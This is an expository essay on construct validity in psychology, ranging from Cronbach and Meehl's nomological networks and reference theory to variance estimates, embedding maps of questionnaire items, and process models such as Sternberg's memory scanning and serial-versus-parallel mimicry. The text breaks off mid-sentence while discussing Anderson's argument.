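Cronbach and Meehl admitted that their laws were statistical and sketchy, and concluded that constructs are vague. Borsboom replies that they overlooked a worse consequence, which is that many different constructs fit the same sketchy laws. His objection seems right, but it applies to the state of psychology and doesn't show that a better network would fail.

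A better network could also contain causal claims. The six principles allow a law that anxiety *makes* people score higher, and the complaining test no longer fits once that law is included. Cronbach and Meehl may have intended this, since they described a construct as an attribute "assumed to be reflected in test performance". Borsboom himself calls their article ambiguous and notes that early commentators read it in opposite ways.

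Lewis's method weakens the contrast between meaning and reference. "The morning star" is a description, and it refers to Venus because exactly one thing fits it. Similarly, a theory with a unique realization gives each of its terms a referent, and whoever asserts the theory asserts that those referents exist. If the theory is true and includes the causal law about the test, both of Borsboom's conditions hold.

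He would still be right that the match between predictions and data is only evidence that they hold. He compares validity to truth, and validation to testing a theory. In his view, a test is either valid or not, regardless of what psychologists have found out so far. So he and his colleagues want validation research to study how an attribute produces the scores.

Borsboom's account also needs something like a network. He says that "intelligence" must refer to a real attribute, but he doesn't explain how the word comes to refer to that attribute and not to another. The philosopher Saul Kripke held that people can fix what a name refers to by a kind of baptism. Someone points at a piece of yellow metal and says "let's call this gold", and the word then refers to that kind of metal even if the speaker is wrong about its properties. Nobody can point at intelligence, but we could let the word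 stand for whatever makes IQ scores differ. IQ tests would then measure intelligence by definition, which was the problem with operational definitions.

Hao's *Refining the Causal Descriptivist Theory for Scientific Terms* gives a parallel from chemistry. If "phlogiston" had meant whatever causes combustion, the word would have referred to oxygen, and phlogiston would exist. To avoid such results, we have to say something about what the attribute is like and what else it does, and that description is already part of a network.

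### Validating what people do with scores

A third view treats tests as instruments, which are neither true nor false. People draw inferences from test scores and act on them. In a widely cited 1989 definition, Samuel Messick made validity an overall judgment of how well evidence and theory support these inferences and actions. Michael Kane has asked test users to set out the argument that leads from the scores to their conclusion.

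This view has a practical advantage. A school might use an arithmetic test to choose pupils for extra lessons, and later use the same scores to decide which teachers to promote. Evidence that the test finds struggling pupils doesn't show that it finds poor teachers, so the school needs a separate argument for each use.

Borsboom objects with an invented "number test", whose only item is "write down a number between 70 and 130". He interprets the scores as measuring no psychological attribute. The evidence for this interpretation is excellent, since the numbers do not correlate with height, IQ or extraversion. The interpretation is therefore valid even though the test plainly isn't. One could reply that Messick and Kane meant only interpretations of the form "this test measures that attribute". Borsboom answers that such an interpretation is correct only if the test does measure the attribute,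 which was the original question.

He also doubts that one judgment can cover everything Messick wanted it to. Suppose a medical school selects students from two ethnic groups by IQ. If the spread of intelligence differs between the groups, the school will generally need a different formula for each to predict how good a doctor someone will become, even if the test measures intelligence equally well in both. To get the best doctors, it might have to admit people from one group at an IQ of 115 and from the other at 120, which applicants would probably consider unfair. If it sets one cut-off for everyone, its predictions will be less accurate. A single judgment of the test's validity would hide the choice between these two policies.

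The third view leaves open whether the construct exists. Messick thought that some attributes are real and others are not, and that validity applies in both cases. Borsboom, Cramer and colleagues (2009) return to the example of phlogiston. If validity is the strength of the evidence for an interpretation, measures of phlogiston were valid until chemists refuted the theory, even though phlogiston never existed.

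Defenders can answer that people were once justified in believing in phlogiston but were still wrong. That answer is reasonable, but it separates whether a claim about a test is well supported from whether it is true. Which of these we call "validity" is mostly a matter of words. *Repositioning Construct Validity Theory* proposes a related separation, between evaluating a theory and validating a test.

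### Disagreeing about the same thing

If changing the network redefines the construct, as Cronbach and Meehl accepted, it is hard to see how two theories could contradict each other. Suppose one psychologist says anxiety reduces free working memory and another says it doesn't. If each psychologist's network fixes what "anxiety" means, they are talking about different states, and both could be right.

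Lewis's idea of near realization helps when the disagreement is small. Both psychologists accept the other four laws of the anxiety network, so the same state may come nearest to fitting both versions. If so, they disagree about what that state does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a formal version of this idea by Holger Andreas, in which interpretations of a theory satisfy it to different degrees and its terms take the interpretations that satisfy it best. He designed it partly for laws that usually hold but have exceptions, so it suits psychology.

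Near realization works less well when researchers split a construct. Cronbach and Meehl expected psychologists to do this, for instance by distinguishing types of anxiety. Suppose they find that one state makes people's palms sweat and another fills their working memory with worries. If the two states fit the old laws about equally well, by Lewis's rule "anxiety" never referred to anything. Most psychologists would instead say they had been talking about two things at once.

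The philosopher Stathis Psillos proposed in 1999 that only a theory's core causal description fixes what a term refers to. This description covers what the thing does to produce certain phenomena. On his account, two theories are about the same thing if what they posit plays the same causal role in those phenomena and the later description keeps the properties that made the thing the kind of thing it was. As the Encyclopedia notes, Psillos did not explain how to recognize these properties.

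According to Hao, he later dropped that requirement. He defended the general approach in *Causal descriptivism and the reference of theoretical terms* (2012). In the later version, a term refers to whatever causes the phenomena in the way the description says. Burning things combine with oxygen instead of releasing it, so oxygen does not play the role chemists gave to phlogiston, and "phlogiston" does not refer to oxygen.

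A core description can contain too much or too little. Early physicists were sure that an electron has a definite position and momentum at all times, which quantum mechanics later contradicted. If that claim belonged to the core, these physicists were not talking about electrons. But if they had meant only "whatever leaves this track", the word "electron" could hardly have failed to refer to something. Psillos trusted scientists to choose descriptions of about the right size. Hao thinks this is too optimistic and adds the experimental conditions to the description. A cloud chamber, which makes the paths of particles visible as trails of droplets, is too coarse to reveal that electrons lack an exact position and momentum. Within the chamber's limits, the old description was correct, and physicists can still build the same chamber to detect electrons.

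In Hao's other case, Joseph Priestley produced a gas in 1774 by focusing sunlight on mercuric oxide. He called it "dephlogisticated air" and explained its behaviour with a false theory. But he knew how to produce the gas and that a candle burned in it with an unusually strong flame, which was enough to pick out oxygen.

For the two psychologists, a core description might be "the lasting trait that makes people sweat when they hear of a failed exam and makes them rate themselves as tense". It doesn't mention working memory, so they can disagree about working memory and still mean the same trait. This works better than treating the whole network as a definition, and it supplies the rule that Cronbach and Meehl lacked for telling central laws from the rest. But it requires that only one trait fits the description, and shame or anger at failing could also make students sweat. Priestley had his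 gas in a vessel and could hold a candle in it, but psychologists can repeat the exam experiment exactly and still not know which state they have produced.

### How much of a score is valid

Few psychologists have tried to build the networks these arguments are about. Schimmack (2021), in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, complains that researchers cite Cronbach and Meehl but rarely follow their advice to estimate how much of a test's variance comes from the construct. He says nobody has ever made such an estimate for the most widely used measure of self-esteem, a ten-item scale from 1965. He warns that findings can be perfectly repeatable and still worthless if the measure is invalid. For example, a psychologist who measured intelligence by hair length would repeatedly find that women are more intelligent than men.

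Schimmack's remedy is structural equation modelling, a statistical method in which the researcher specifies which constructs are supposed to affect which scores, then estimates the strength of each effect from the correlations. He thinks Cronbach and Meehl would have called this a network if the method had existed in 1955.

One needs at least three ways of measuring the construct. Suppose people's ratings of themselves correlate .40 with their friends' ratings of them. Each rating might owe 40 per cent of its variance to the trait, or one might owe all of it and the other only 16 per cent, and the correlation would be the same. A third measure removes the ambiguity. Schimmack reports how mothers, fathers and teachers rated whether children listen. The mothers' ratings correlated .558 with the fathers' and .450 with the teachers', and the fathers' correlated .436 with the teachers'. If the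 three ratings have nothing in common except how well the child listens, each of these correlations is the product of two raters' correlations with listening. The share of variance in the mothers' ratings that comes from listening is then

(.558 × .450) / .436 = .58

The same method gives a share of .54 for fathers and .35 for teachers. From the few studies that have used several methods, Schimmack concludes that about 30 to 50 per cent of the variance in rating scales is valid. He considers measures with less than 30 per cent valid variance nearly useless for testing theories.

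But we cannot tell from these calculations what the ratings have in common. The same people also rated how organized the children were, and when Schimmack fitted a model to all the ratings, the constructs "listening" and "organized" correlated .99. The 58 per cent may therefore come from some broader quality, such as being easy to manage. Parents also talk to each other about their children, which would make their ratings more alike and inflate the figures for both parents. Schimmack has a good answer to Borsboom's refusal to speak of degrees of validity, but his numbers depend on the causal assumptions in his model.

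Kane doubts that psychologists in most areas have theories strong enough for this kind of work. Schimmack is more hopeful because industrial psychologists have produced estimates with only rudimentary theories.

The model's more basic causal assumption, that one construct causes all the ratings, may also be wrong. *Deconstructing the construct*, by Schmittmann, Cramer, Borsboom and colleagues, suggests that an attribute may instead be a system of observable things that affect each other. Depression, for example, might consist partly of sleeplessness that causes tiredness and tiredness that causes poor concentration, with no single state causing them all. If so, a depression test has no common cause to detect, and the causal definition of validity does not apply in its simple form. Schimmack objects that this approach treats each questionnaire item as a perfect measure of a symptom, and that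 a father's rating of a child can hardly cause the teacher's. This is a fair criticism of models built from ratings, but it leaves open whether the symptoms themselves cause each other.

### A map of half a million questions

Larsen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *ALIGNS*, agree that seventy years of research have not produced the laws of anxiety. They attribute this to limits on questionnaire length. People will answer only so many questions, so a typical study can compare only 7 to 30 items at a time. Their system avoids this limit by comparing the wording of the questions, without asking anyone to answer them.

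Larsen and colleagues started with a language model, Llama3-8B, which turns each item into a list of 4,096 numbers, called an embedding. They then trained it on sets of three items, two from the same construct and one from a different construct, according to the researchers who had written or catalogued them. Training moved the embeddings of the first two closer together and the third further away. Given one pair of items from the same construct and one pair from different constructs, the original model rated the same-construct pair as more similar about 91 per cent of the time. Training raised this to about 96 per cent. They used the trained model to make three maps, which together contain over 550,000 items, and used a statistical procedure to group the items into dimensions.

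Larsen and colleagues tried one of the maps on two carefully developed American questionnaires, one with 31 items for anxiety and the other with 35 for depression. The embeddings of the anxiety items correlated .75 with each other on average, and those of the depression items .78, but the correlation between the two sets was nearly as high, at .68. For example, "I felt indecisive" counts towards anxiety and "I had trouble making decisions" towards depression, although they mean almost the same thing. When all 66 items were placed on the map, most fell under a general dimension of emotional distress. Few of the anxiety items fell under the map's two anxiety dimensions.

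Someone who finds that the two questionnaires correlate highly should first check whether they contain the same questions. Larsen's earlier work also found that people tend to answer similarly worded items in similar ways, so the map can suggest which items people are likely to answer alike. But some of its placements are odd. For example, it assigned "I put aside the other activities I enjoy and I concentrate on sport", from a scale of determination in athletes, to a dimension called "group dynamics".

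Larsen and colleagues call their maps nomological networks, but the maps contain no laws. A law about anxiety describes what happens to people under certain conditions, for example that people prone to anxiety sweat more after bad news. The maps record how similar two sentences are, and this similarity is the same in both directions, so it cannot represent one state causing another. The model also learned from the researchers' own assignments of items to constructs, so its agreement with them is poor evidence that those assignments were right.

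The finding about anxiety and depression is therefore about two questionnaires. Similar questions can be about different states, and different states can occur together, as thunder and lightning do. Larsen and colleagues mention that some drugs for anxiety do not help patients with depression and may harm them. A difference in how two states respond to the same drug is a reason to think they are distinct, and comparing the wording of the questions could not have revealed that difference.

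## Testing theories of the steps between stimulus and response

We can't tell how a person arrives at an answer from the wording of the question or its correlations with other questions. When Ruth reads "I often feel tense" and ticks "agree", she may be remembering last week, comparing herself with her friends, or agreeing because she agrees with most things. The anxiety network doesn't cover these processes, because its main laws describe how students differ from one another.

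A process theory specifies the internal states and operations that lead from a stimulus to a response, and the order in which they occur. For the questionnaire, the theory might be that Ruth reads the statement, recalls occasions when she felt tense, judges how frequent they were, and picks the matching box. Nobody observes the recalling or the judging, so these are constructs too, and a network of laws can define them as it defines anxiety. But these laws describe what happens next in one person rather than which of two people will score higher.

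Researchers seldom collect evidence of this kind about tests. Zumbo and Hubley (2017) note in *Understanding and Investigating Response Processes in Validation Research* that the main American standards for testing list "response processes" among five sources of evidence for validity, but never define the term. They propose that it should cover the mechanisms that underlie what people do, think or feel when they respond to an item and that produce differences in scores. For example, a habit of complaining would count if it affected people's answers to an anxiety questionnaire.

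### Operations and correlations

In 1983 the psychologist Susan Embretson distinguished two things a researcher can know about a test. Construct representation concerns the operations, strategies and knowledge people use to answer the items. Nomothetic span concerns how the scores correlate with other measures. For example, the correlations of test X with sweating and with friends' ratings are evidence about its nomothetic span.

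A test can have a wide span even if nobody knows how people choose their answers. The Psychopathic Deviate scale predicts many kinds of behaviour, but its makers picked answers that set certain patients apart and had no theory of how people chose them.

The reverse is also possible. Suppose psychologists know every step by which people decide whether two letters are the same, and all adults take almost the same time to do it. The small differences in their scores would be mostly measurement error, so the scores would correlate with hardly anything. The task would be useless for choosing employees, but it could still be an excellent way to study how people compare letters.

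Cronbach and Meehl gave an example of what a study of process can reveal. Lucas studied how people worked through the Relative Movement Test, an aptitude test used by the United States Navy, and showed that it involved two abilities, spatial visualization and mathematical reasoning.

This matters to anyone who uses the scores, because people with equal scores may benefit differently from the same training. Suppose each problem requires a person to picture the situation correctly and then calculate correctly, and that success at one step doesn't affect the chance of success at the other. One recruit pictures correctly 90 per cent of the time and calculates correctly 50 per cent of the time. Another pictures correctly 50 per cent of the time and calculates correctly 90 per cent of the time. Each will solve .9 × .5 = 45 per cent of the problems. If a course in mathematics raised both recruits'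 success at calculating to 95 per cent, the first would solve about 86 per cent of the problems and the second only about 48 per cent. *Multicomponent Latent Trait Models for Complex Tasks* (Embretson and Yang, 2006) describes statistical models for tests like this one, which involve several abilities.

### Predicting which items are hard

Embretson's strategy for testing a process theory was to use it to predict the difficulty of each item. If solving an item requires certain operations, then an item that requires more of them, or harder ones, should be harder to solve. The simplest version makes difficulty a weighted sum:

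b = c + w₁q₁ + w₂q₂ + ...

Here b is the difficulty of an item, q₁ is the number of times it requires the first operation, w₁ is how much each use of that operation adds to the difficulty, and c is a constant.

Take a test of matrix problems. Each problem shows a grid of figures with one missing, and the person has to work out what belongs in the gap. In one problem, the figures might gain a dot at each step to the right, and also get darker at each step down. That makes two rules. A theorist proposes that people look for one rule at a time and hold each rule in memory while they look for the next. Every further rule is another chance to fail. Suppose that data from many people give

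b = −1.0 + 0.8 × (number of rules)

To turn a difficulty into a prediction about answers, we also need a law that connects difficulty with ability. A common one is

probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b)))

where θ is the person's ability, measured on the same scale as b. Someone whose ability equals the difficulty of an item has an even chance of solving it. For a person with an ability of 1, the two formulas give these predictions:

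| Rules | Difficulty | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.2 | 77% |
| 2 | 0.6 | 60% |
| 3 | 1.4 | 40% |
| 4 | 2.2 | 23% |

Evidence would count against the theory if it showed that problems with three rules were no harder than problems with one, or that problems with the same number of rules differed greatly in difficulty. In the second case, something other than the rules would be making problems hard, perhaps the number of shapes in each figure. But the theorist chose the constants −1.0 and 0.8 to fit the data, and two constants can fit any two difficulties perfectly. A real test therefore needs problems with at least three different numbers of rules, and preferably some problems that weren't used to choose the constants.

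Suppose the theorist fits the constants to problems with one, two and three rules, then writes new problems with four. If people with an ability of 1 solve 60 per cent of these instead of 23 per cent, the prediction has failed badly. As with any failed prediction, something other than the theory may be wrong. People may have found the answer by ruling out the other options, without looking for all the rules. The theorist can check this by asking people to draw the missing figure.

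In *Measuring Human Intelligence with Artificial Intelligence*, Embretson describes a system that relies on such predictions. A computer creates new items while a person is taking the test, choosing features that make them as informative as possible about that person's ability. Nobody has answered these items before, so the system has to predict their difficulty from their features.

Even a successful model of this kind leaves much of the process unknown. More rules might also make a problem harder if people looked for all the rules at once and had less attention for each. Response times can reveal more about the steps than accuracy can.

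### Scanning a memorized list

Sternberg (1966), in *High-Speed Scanning in Human Memory*, reported two experiments on how people look something up in recent memory. In the first, eight students saw between one and six different digits, one after another, for 1.2 seconds each. Two seconds later, they received a warning signal and then saw a test digit. As quickly as possible, they pulled one lever if the test digit had been in the list and another if it had not. They then tried to recall the list in order. After some practice, each student completed 144 trials. They pulled the wrong lever on only 1.3 per cent of trials, so the main measure of interest was response time.

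Average response time rose with the length of the list in almost a straight line, by 37.9 milliseconds for each additional digit. The line, extended back to a list of no digits, started at 397.2 milliseconds. Sternberg explained this with a theory that we can write as a small network. Its hidden states are the list in memory, an internal representation of the test digit, and a record of whether anything has matched. Its laws are:

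- The person first forms the representation of the test digit, which takes the same time whatever the length of the list.
- The person then compares it with the digits in memory one at a time. Each comparison takes c milliseconds on average, and the comparisons continue to the end of the list even after a match.
- The person then answers "yes" if there has been a match and "no" otherwise. This also takes the same time for any list.

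If a is the total time for the first and last steps, and s is the number of digits in the list, then

response time = a + c × s

With Sternberg's figures, the predicted time is 397 + 38 × 2 = 473 milliseconds for two digits and 397 + 38 × 6 = 625 for six.

Surprisingly, people continue comparing after they find a match. Sternberg derived what would happen if they stopped instead. When the test digit isn't in the list, they would still have to make all s comparisons. When it is, it is equally likely to be at any position, so they would make (s + 1)/2 comparisons on average. For a list of six digits, that is 3.5 comparisons instead of 6. If each comparison took about 38 milliseconds, a "yes" would come about 95 milliseconds sooner than a "no", and each additional digit would add about 38 milliseconds to a "no" but only 19 to a "yes".

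For lists of two to six digits, the two slopes differed by only 3.1 milliseconds, with a standard error of 3.2, which is close to the zero that the theory predicts and far from 19. Lists of one digit fit less well, because a "yes" was 50 milliseconds faster than a "no", but this difference did not recur in the second experiment. Sternberg also suggested that scanning to the end might be efficient if checking for a match is slow and people can't do it while scanning, because checking once at the end is then quicker than checking after every comparison.

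In the second experiment, six students used the same list of one, two or four digits for a whole series of trials. By the time of a typical response they had used the list about 120 times, yet response time still rose by 38.3 milliseconds per digit, almost exactly as before. In other experiments, Sternberg found that response times did not change when people also had to remember material irrelevant to the answer. Longer lists therefore seem to slow people down by giving them more to search rather than more to remember.

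"Comparison" is a construct defined by its place in the sequence and its effect on response times. The 38 milliseconds measure how long a comparison takes only if the network is right. The students couldn't have supplied this figure. They reported silently repeating the digits, but people can say digits to themselves only about a quarter as fast as the scanning rate of 25 to 30 per second. Sternberg therefore concluded that the repeating was a separate process that kept the list in memory. He also calculated that the times rose too steeply for one kind of simultaneous comparison, though other rival processes can produce the same straight line.

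### Turning an object in the mind

In another classic experiment, people's reports of what they were doing agreed with the theory. Shepard and Metzler (1971), in *Mental Rotation of Three-Dimensional Objects*, showed eight adults 1,600 pairs of drawings. Each drawing showed an object made of ten cubes, joined face to face into an arm with three right-angled bends. In half of the pairs, the two objects had the same shape, and their orientations differed by 0 to 180 degrees in steps of 20. In the other half, one object was a mirror image of the other, so no rotation could make them match. People pulled one lever for "same" and another for "different".

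Mirror images have the same parts joined at the same angles, so people could not easily reach the answer by spotting a feature that only one object had. All eight said that they imagined turning one object until it lined up with the other, and that they could not do this faster than a certain speed. The hidden state in this theory is the orientation of the imagined object, and the laws are:

- The person forms an image of a three-dimensional object from one of the drawings.
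- The person turns the image at a constant rate of r degrees per second until it lines up with the other object.
- The person then compares the two shapes and responds.

If the first and last steps take a seconds in total, whatever the angle, then

response time = a + angle / r

Shepard and Metzler found that people took about 1 second when the objects were already aligned, and estimated that they rotated the image at an average of roughly 60 degrees per second. The formula predicts 2 seconds for a difference of 60 degrees, 3 seconds for 120 and 4 seconds for 180. People's averages at 180 degrees ranged from 4 to 6 seconds, so some rotated the image more slowly than 60 degrees per second. Each person's time increased linearly with the angle.

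The theory assumes that people mentally turn an object rather than a picture, so it also predicts that response times will rise with angle at a similar rate whether the object turns in depth or in the plane of the page. In half of the "same" pairs, one drawing was simply the other rotated on the page. In the rest, the object had turned in depth, which changes the outlines in the drawing and can hide or reveal whole faces of the cubes. Someone who could mentally turn only flat pictures would need a different and probably slower method for these pairs. But the times for the two kinds of pair rose at nearly the same rate, and at large angles people were, if anything, slightly faster with turns in depth.

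People might have spent part of the time deciding which way to turn the object. Shepard and Metzler therefore compared sessions that mixed the two kinds of turn with sessions in which people knew the axis and direction in advance. Knowing these reduced the time by at most 20 per cent, which suggested that the turning itself might take about 80 per cent. This estimate is rough because people may not have fully used what they knew in advance.

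The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the experiment seemed to show that people think partly with analog representations, which challenged the view of the mind as a digital computer. An analog representation of orientation would change smoothly as the imagined object turned. The straight line fits that idea, but a process that turned the object in many small jumps would take just as long.

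### Changing one step at a time

If a process consists of separate steps, an experimenter should be able to change one of them without changing the others. In *Separate modifiability, mental modules, and the use of pure and composite measures* (2001), Sternberg calls this selective influence and illustrates it with an experiment by Seth Roberts on ten rats.

The rats had learned that pressing a lever would bring food once a light or a sound had been on for a certain time. On some trials no food came, and they pressed faster and faster until about when it was due, then slowed down. When Roberts changed the time of food from 20 to 40 seconds, the rats pressed fastest 20 seconds later, but their top speed hardly changed (it fell by 1.3 presses a minute, with a standard error of 2.5). When he raised the proportion of trials with food from 20 to 80 per cent, the top speed rose by 42 presses a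 minute, but its timing moved by only about a second. The rats seem to have one process that keeps time and another that controls how hard they work.

This conclusion required both changes. If Roberts had changed only the time of food, the top speed might have stayed the same because nothing could alter it. The second change ruled this out by altering the top speed.

Roberts had a separate measure for each process, but in his own experiments Sternberg had only the total response time. In 1868, the Dutch physiologist F. C. Donders tried to time single steps by giving people two tasks, one of which seemed to require an extra step, and subtracting one time from the other. This works only if adding a step doesn't change the others. In *The discovery of processing stages* (1969), Sternberg proposed using a single task instead and looking for manipulations whose effects on the average response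 time add together.

Suppose an experimenter blurs the test digit in the memory experiment. If the blur only makes the digit harder to read, it should slow only the first step and so add the same time for every list. If it also makes the digit harder to compare with the digits in memory, it should add more time for longer lists. The table shows both predictions in milliseconds, assuming that the blur adds 60 to the first step and, in the last row, another 10 to each comparison.

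| | List of 2 | List of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Clear digit | 473 | 625 |
| Blur slows only the first step | 533 | 685 |
| Blur also slows each comparison | 553 | 745 |

If the blur adds 60 milliseconds for both lists, this supports, together, the claims that blur and list length affect different steps and that the times of the steps add up. If the added time differs between the lists, at least one of these claims is false, but the result doesn't show which.

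The times will not add up if steps overlap, and steps do sometimes overlap. Sternberg describes an experiment by Osman and colleagues in which a letter or a digit appeared on the left or right of a screen. People had to choose which hand to use from its position, and whether to respond at all from whether it was a letter or a digit. Electrical recordings from the scalp showed that people began to prepare the correct hand after about 170 milliseconds, whether the letters and digits were easy or hard to tell apart. The recordings for "respond" and "don't respond" separated 43 milliseconds later when the letters and digits were hard to tell apart. People had therefore started preparing a hand before they knew whether to respond.

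Meehl's complaint about large samples does not apply to a theory of separate steps. Such a theory predicts that certain differences are zero, and more precise data make that a harder test to pass. But an experiment that is too small will also fail to find a difference, even if there is one. Sternberg therefore asks researchers to report how large a difference they could have detected, and not to treat a nonsignificant result as proof that nothing changed.

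He also warns that a manipulation must change how long a step takes without changing which steps people use. This is easy to get wrong. Sternberg's first experiment required students to recall the whole list after each response, a seemingly harmless check that they had memorized it. *Effect of a simple experimental control* compared people who had to recall the list with people who did not. Those who had to recall it were consistently slower, and their times for "yes" responses followed a differently shaped curve. The scanning measures were related to memory span only when people had to recall the list. This small change in procedure altered the task's nomothetic span, probably because it changed what people were doing.

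### From a group to one person

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2003), in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, argue that constructs that explain differences between people should not be treated as causes at work inside each person. In their imaginary example, Albert Einstein takes a test item that asks him to continue the series 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8. He reads it, holds the numbers in working memory, tries out some rules, realizes that each number is the sum of the two before it, and writes 13. This account includes perception, memory and insight, but no step that involves intelligence. Intelligence explains why Einstein scores higher than someone else without being part of how he reached 13.

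People with the same level of intelligence may also differ in the processes behind their answers. Borsboom and colleagues imagine John and Peter, who are equally intelligent and both fail a test item. John has trouble remembering a series of patterns, and Peter has trouble imagining objects rotating. A thermometer, by contrast, produces a low reading in the same way every time.

Even a probability can describe a group without describing anyone in it. In the matrix test, people with an ability of 1 solve 40 per cent of the problems with three rules. Each of these people might have a 40 per cent chance of solving any one such problem, or 40 per cent of them might be certain to solve it and the rest certain to fail. The test results would be the same in both cases. To tell them apart, we would have to give one person the same problem repeatedly and erase the memory of it each time.

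Two constructs can even be related in one direction across people and in the opposite direction within each person. Suppose Ruth's anxiety is usually 7 on a scale of 10 and Tom's is usually 3. Ruth prepares more carefully, so she usually makes three mistakes in an arithmetic test and Tom makes six. But each of them makes one more mistake for every point their anxiety rises above its usual level. A psychologist who tests them both on a normal day will find that the more anxious person makes fewer mistakes. She would be wrong to conclude that making Tom more anxious would improve his arithmetic.

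Studying many people does not solve the problem. Borsboom and colleagues cite simulations by Peter Molenaar and others in which one artificial person's responses over time depended on a single underlying factor, another's on two, and so on. When the researchers analysed everyone's responses at a single moment, a model with only one or two factors fitted the group very well, although it was wrong for most of the individuals.

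The remedy is to measure the same people repeatedly. If Ruth's sweating, worry and tension vary from day to day in the same pattern as they vary between students, one construct may apply to both. Borsboom and colleagues think this is plausible for passing states such as mood or anxiety. It can't work for a trait that never changes in a person, because such a trait can't explain why she behaves differently on Tuesday than on Monday. They call it embarrassing that psychologists don't know which of their constructs apply within individuals, and they recommend work like Embretson's, which connects differences in scores with the operations behind them.

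Averages can mislead in experiments on processes too. *Individual differences in Sternberg's memory scanning task* (2009) found that people search their memory in different ways. Some scanned the whole list of digits, but only when they also had to recall it. Others stopped at a match, and others gave responses that fit a search of all the digits at once with limited resources. Suppose half of a group scan to the end and half stop at a match, and a comparison takes 38 milliseconds for everyone. Each additional digit will then delay a "yes" by 38 milliseconds for the first half and 19 for the second. The average delay will be 28.5 milliseconds per digit, although nobody in the group has that delay.

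Shepard and Metzler guarded against this by fitting a separate line to each person's times for each kind of turn. All 16 sets of times rose steadily with the angle, and none showed a significant curve, so the straight line in their results did not come from averaging across people.

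## Different hidden processes that produce the same behaviour

Even when all the results come from one person, two different hidden processes can predict exactly the same observations. This is called mimicry, and collecting more data of the same kind does not help to distinguish the two processes. An investigator who gives one theory a probability of .6 and its mimic .4 will still do so after ten thousand trials, because every result was equally likely under both.

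In a well-known case, Sternberg concluded that people scan a memorized list one digit at a time. Within a few years, several psychologists worked out that people who compare all the digits at once could produce the same straight line of response times. Townsend, who contributed to this work, reviews it in *Serial vs. Parallel Processing* (1990).

### Checking two letters

Suppose a person sees two letters, A and B, and has to check both. In the serial model, the person checks one and then the other, starting with A as often as with B. Each check takes an exponentially distributed time with a mean of 40 milliseconds, so it has about a 1 in 40 chance of finishing in the next millisecond, however long it has already lasted. On average, the first check finishes after 40 milliseconds and the second after 80.

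In the parallel model, the person starts both checks at once but divides the effort between them. Each check runs at half speed, so its chance of finishing in the next millisecond is about 1 in 80. When one check finishes, the other gets all the effort, and its chance of finishing per millisecond rises to 1 in 40.

The probability that neither parallel check has finished after t milliseconds is

e^(−t/80) × e^(−t/80) = e^(−t/40)

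This is also the probability that the first serial check is still running. The first completions therefore have the same distribution in both models, with a mean of 40 milliseconds. In the parallel model, the remaining check has already been running for a while, but with exponential times this brings it no nearer to finishing. At full speed it needs another 40 milliseconds on average, just like a serial check that has only now begun. So the second completion comes after 80 milliseconds on average in both models, and in both the probability that it takes longer than t is

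e^(−t/40) × (1 + t/40)

In both models, for example, 41 per cent of trials take the person more than 80 milliseconds to finish. A and B also finish first equally often in both models. An experimenter who recorded the order and time of every completion could not tell which model was right.

Yet the models describe different events. A serial checker finishes one letter before starting the other, while a parallel checker starts both at the same time. Townsend stresses that a parallel machine made of wires, gears or neurons works differently from a serial one, even if the same mathematics describes the results of both in a particular experiment.

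The same sharing of effort reproduces Sternberg's straight line. If a person divides the effort among all the digits and redistributes it whenever a comparison finishes, every extra digit adds the same average time. Sternberg had excluded a different parallel process, in which people compare each digit at full speed however many others there are. The last comparison would still finish later for longer lists, because one of many comparisons is likely to be slow. If each comparison took 40 milliseconds on average, the last would finish after an average of 40 milliseconds for one digit, 60 for two, 73 for three and 83 for four. Each extra digit adds less time than the one before, so this process would produce a curve instead of the straight line Sternberg found.

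### Blurring one letter

An experimenter can try to break the tie by changing something. Suppose she blurs letter A, so that checking it at full speed takes 80 milliseconds on average instead of 40. The models now differ in some ways but not in others:

| | Serial | Parallel |
|---|---|---|
| Average time of first completion | 60 ms | 53 ms |
| Trials on which the blurred letter finishes first | 50% | 33% |
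| Average time of second completion | 120 ms | 120 ms |

In the serial model, the first check takes 80 milliseconds on half the trials and 40 on the other half, for an average of 60. In the parallel model, the chance of finishing in the next millisecond is about 1 in 160 for the blurred letter and 1 in 80 for the clear one, or 3 in 160 for either, so the first check takes about 53 milliseconds on average. The time to finish both letters is the same in the two models because the amount of work is the same, however the person divides it, so an experimenter who measured only the total would find no difference. To learn about the first completion, she could make both letters targets and ask people to name whichever they find first.

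A defender of the serial model could answer that people start with the clear letter on two-thirds of trials, which would make the first two rows of the table match. But the first check would then average 80 milliseconds when the blurred letter finished first and 40 when the clear one did, whereas the parallel model predicts 53 in both cases. To match those times too, the defender would have to say that a blurred letter takes 53 milliseconds if checked first and 80 if second, while a clear letter takes 53 if first and 40 if second. This is mathematically possible. As Townsend notes, serial models of response times are in some respects more general than parallel ones, so results can support a parallel model without refuting every serial one. But apart from the data, there is no reason to expect a blurred letter to be quicker to check when it comes first.

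Other experiments can separate larger classes of models. In one kind, every item on the screen is a target, and the experimenter varies the number of items. Someone who checks one item at a time finds a target at the first check, so extra targets don't help. Someone who checks all the items at once, each at full speed, finds a target sooner when there are more of them, because if each check takes 40 milliseconds on average, the faster of two takes only 20 on average. A speed-up would also refute the model in which two simultaneous checks share a fixed amount of effort, because in that model the first check to finish still takes 40 milliseconds on average. Townsend judged that such experiments mostly favoured parallel processing.

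In another kind of experiment, people see five items together for 200 milliseconds, or see each item alone for 200 milliseconds in turn. If people check items one at a time, they have only about 40 milliseconds for each when all five appear together, so they should make more mistakes than when the items appear in turn. Two studies of this kind, published in 1969 and 1972, supported parallel processing. But Townsend warns that such findings may not hold for other kinds of material. With complicated patterns, for example, people seem to check one at a time.

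### Pictures, descriptions and Anderson's proof

After the rotation experiments, psychologists disagreed about what people rotate in their minds. Some, including Stephen Kosslyn and Allan Paivio, thought visual images have their own format, suited to spatial information. Others thought the mind stores what people see and what they read in the same abstract format, as propositions (statements that can be true or false). On this view, an imagined letter R is something like a list of lines, lengths and angles.

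Different representations can lead to the same answer. Simon's *On the Forms of Mental Representation* describes three ways to find out whether two lines in a geometrical figure cross. One can prove that they must, solve a pair of equations for the lines, or draw the figure and look.

In *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, Anderson (1978) argued that behaviour alone could never settle the dispute over how mental images are represented. His starting point was that a theory of representation predicts nothing until it specifies the processes that use the representation. A complete theory needs a process E that encodes a stimulus S as an internal representation, a process T that changes one representation into another, and a process D that turns the final representation into a response.

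Now take a second theory with different representations. It can mimic the first if there is a translation f that meets three conditions:

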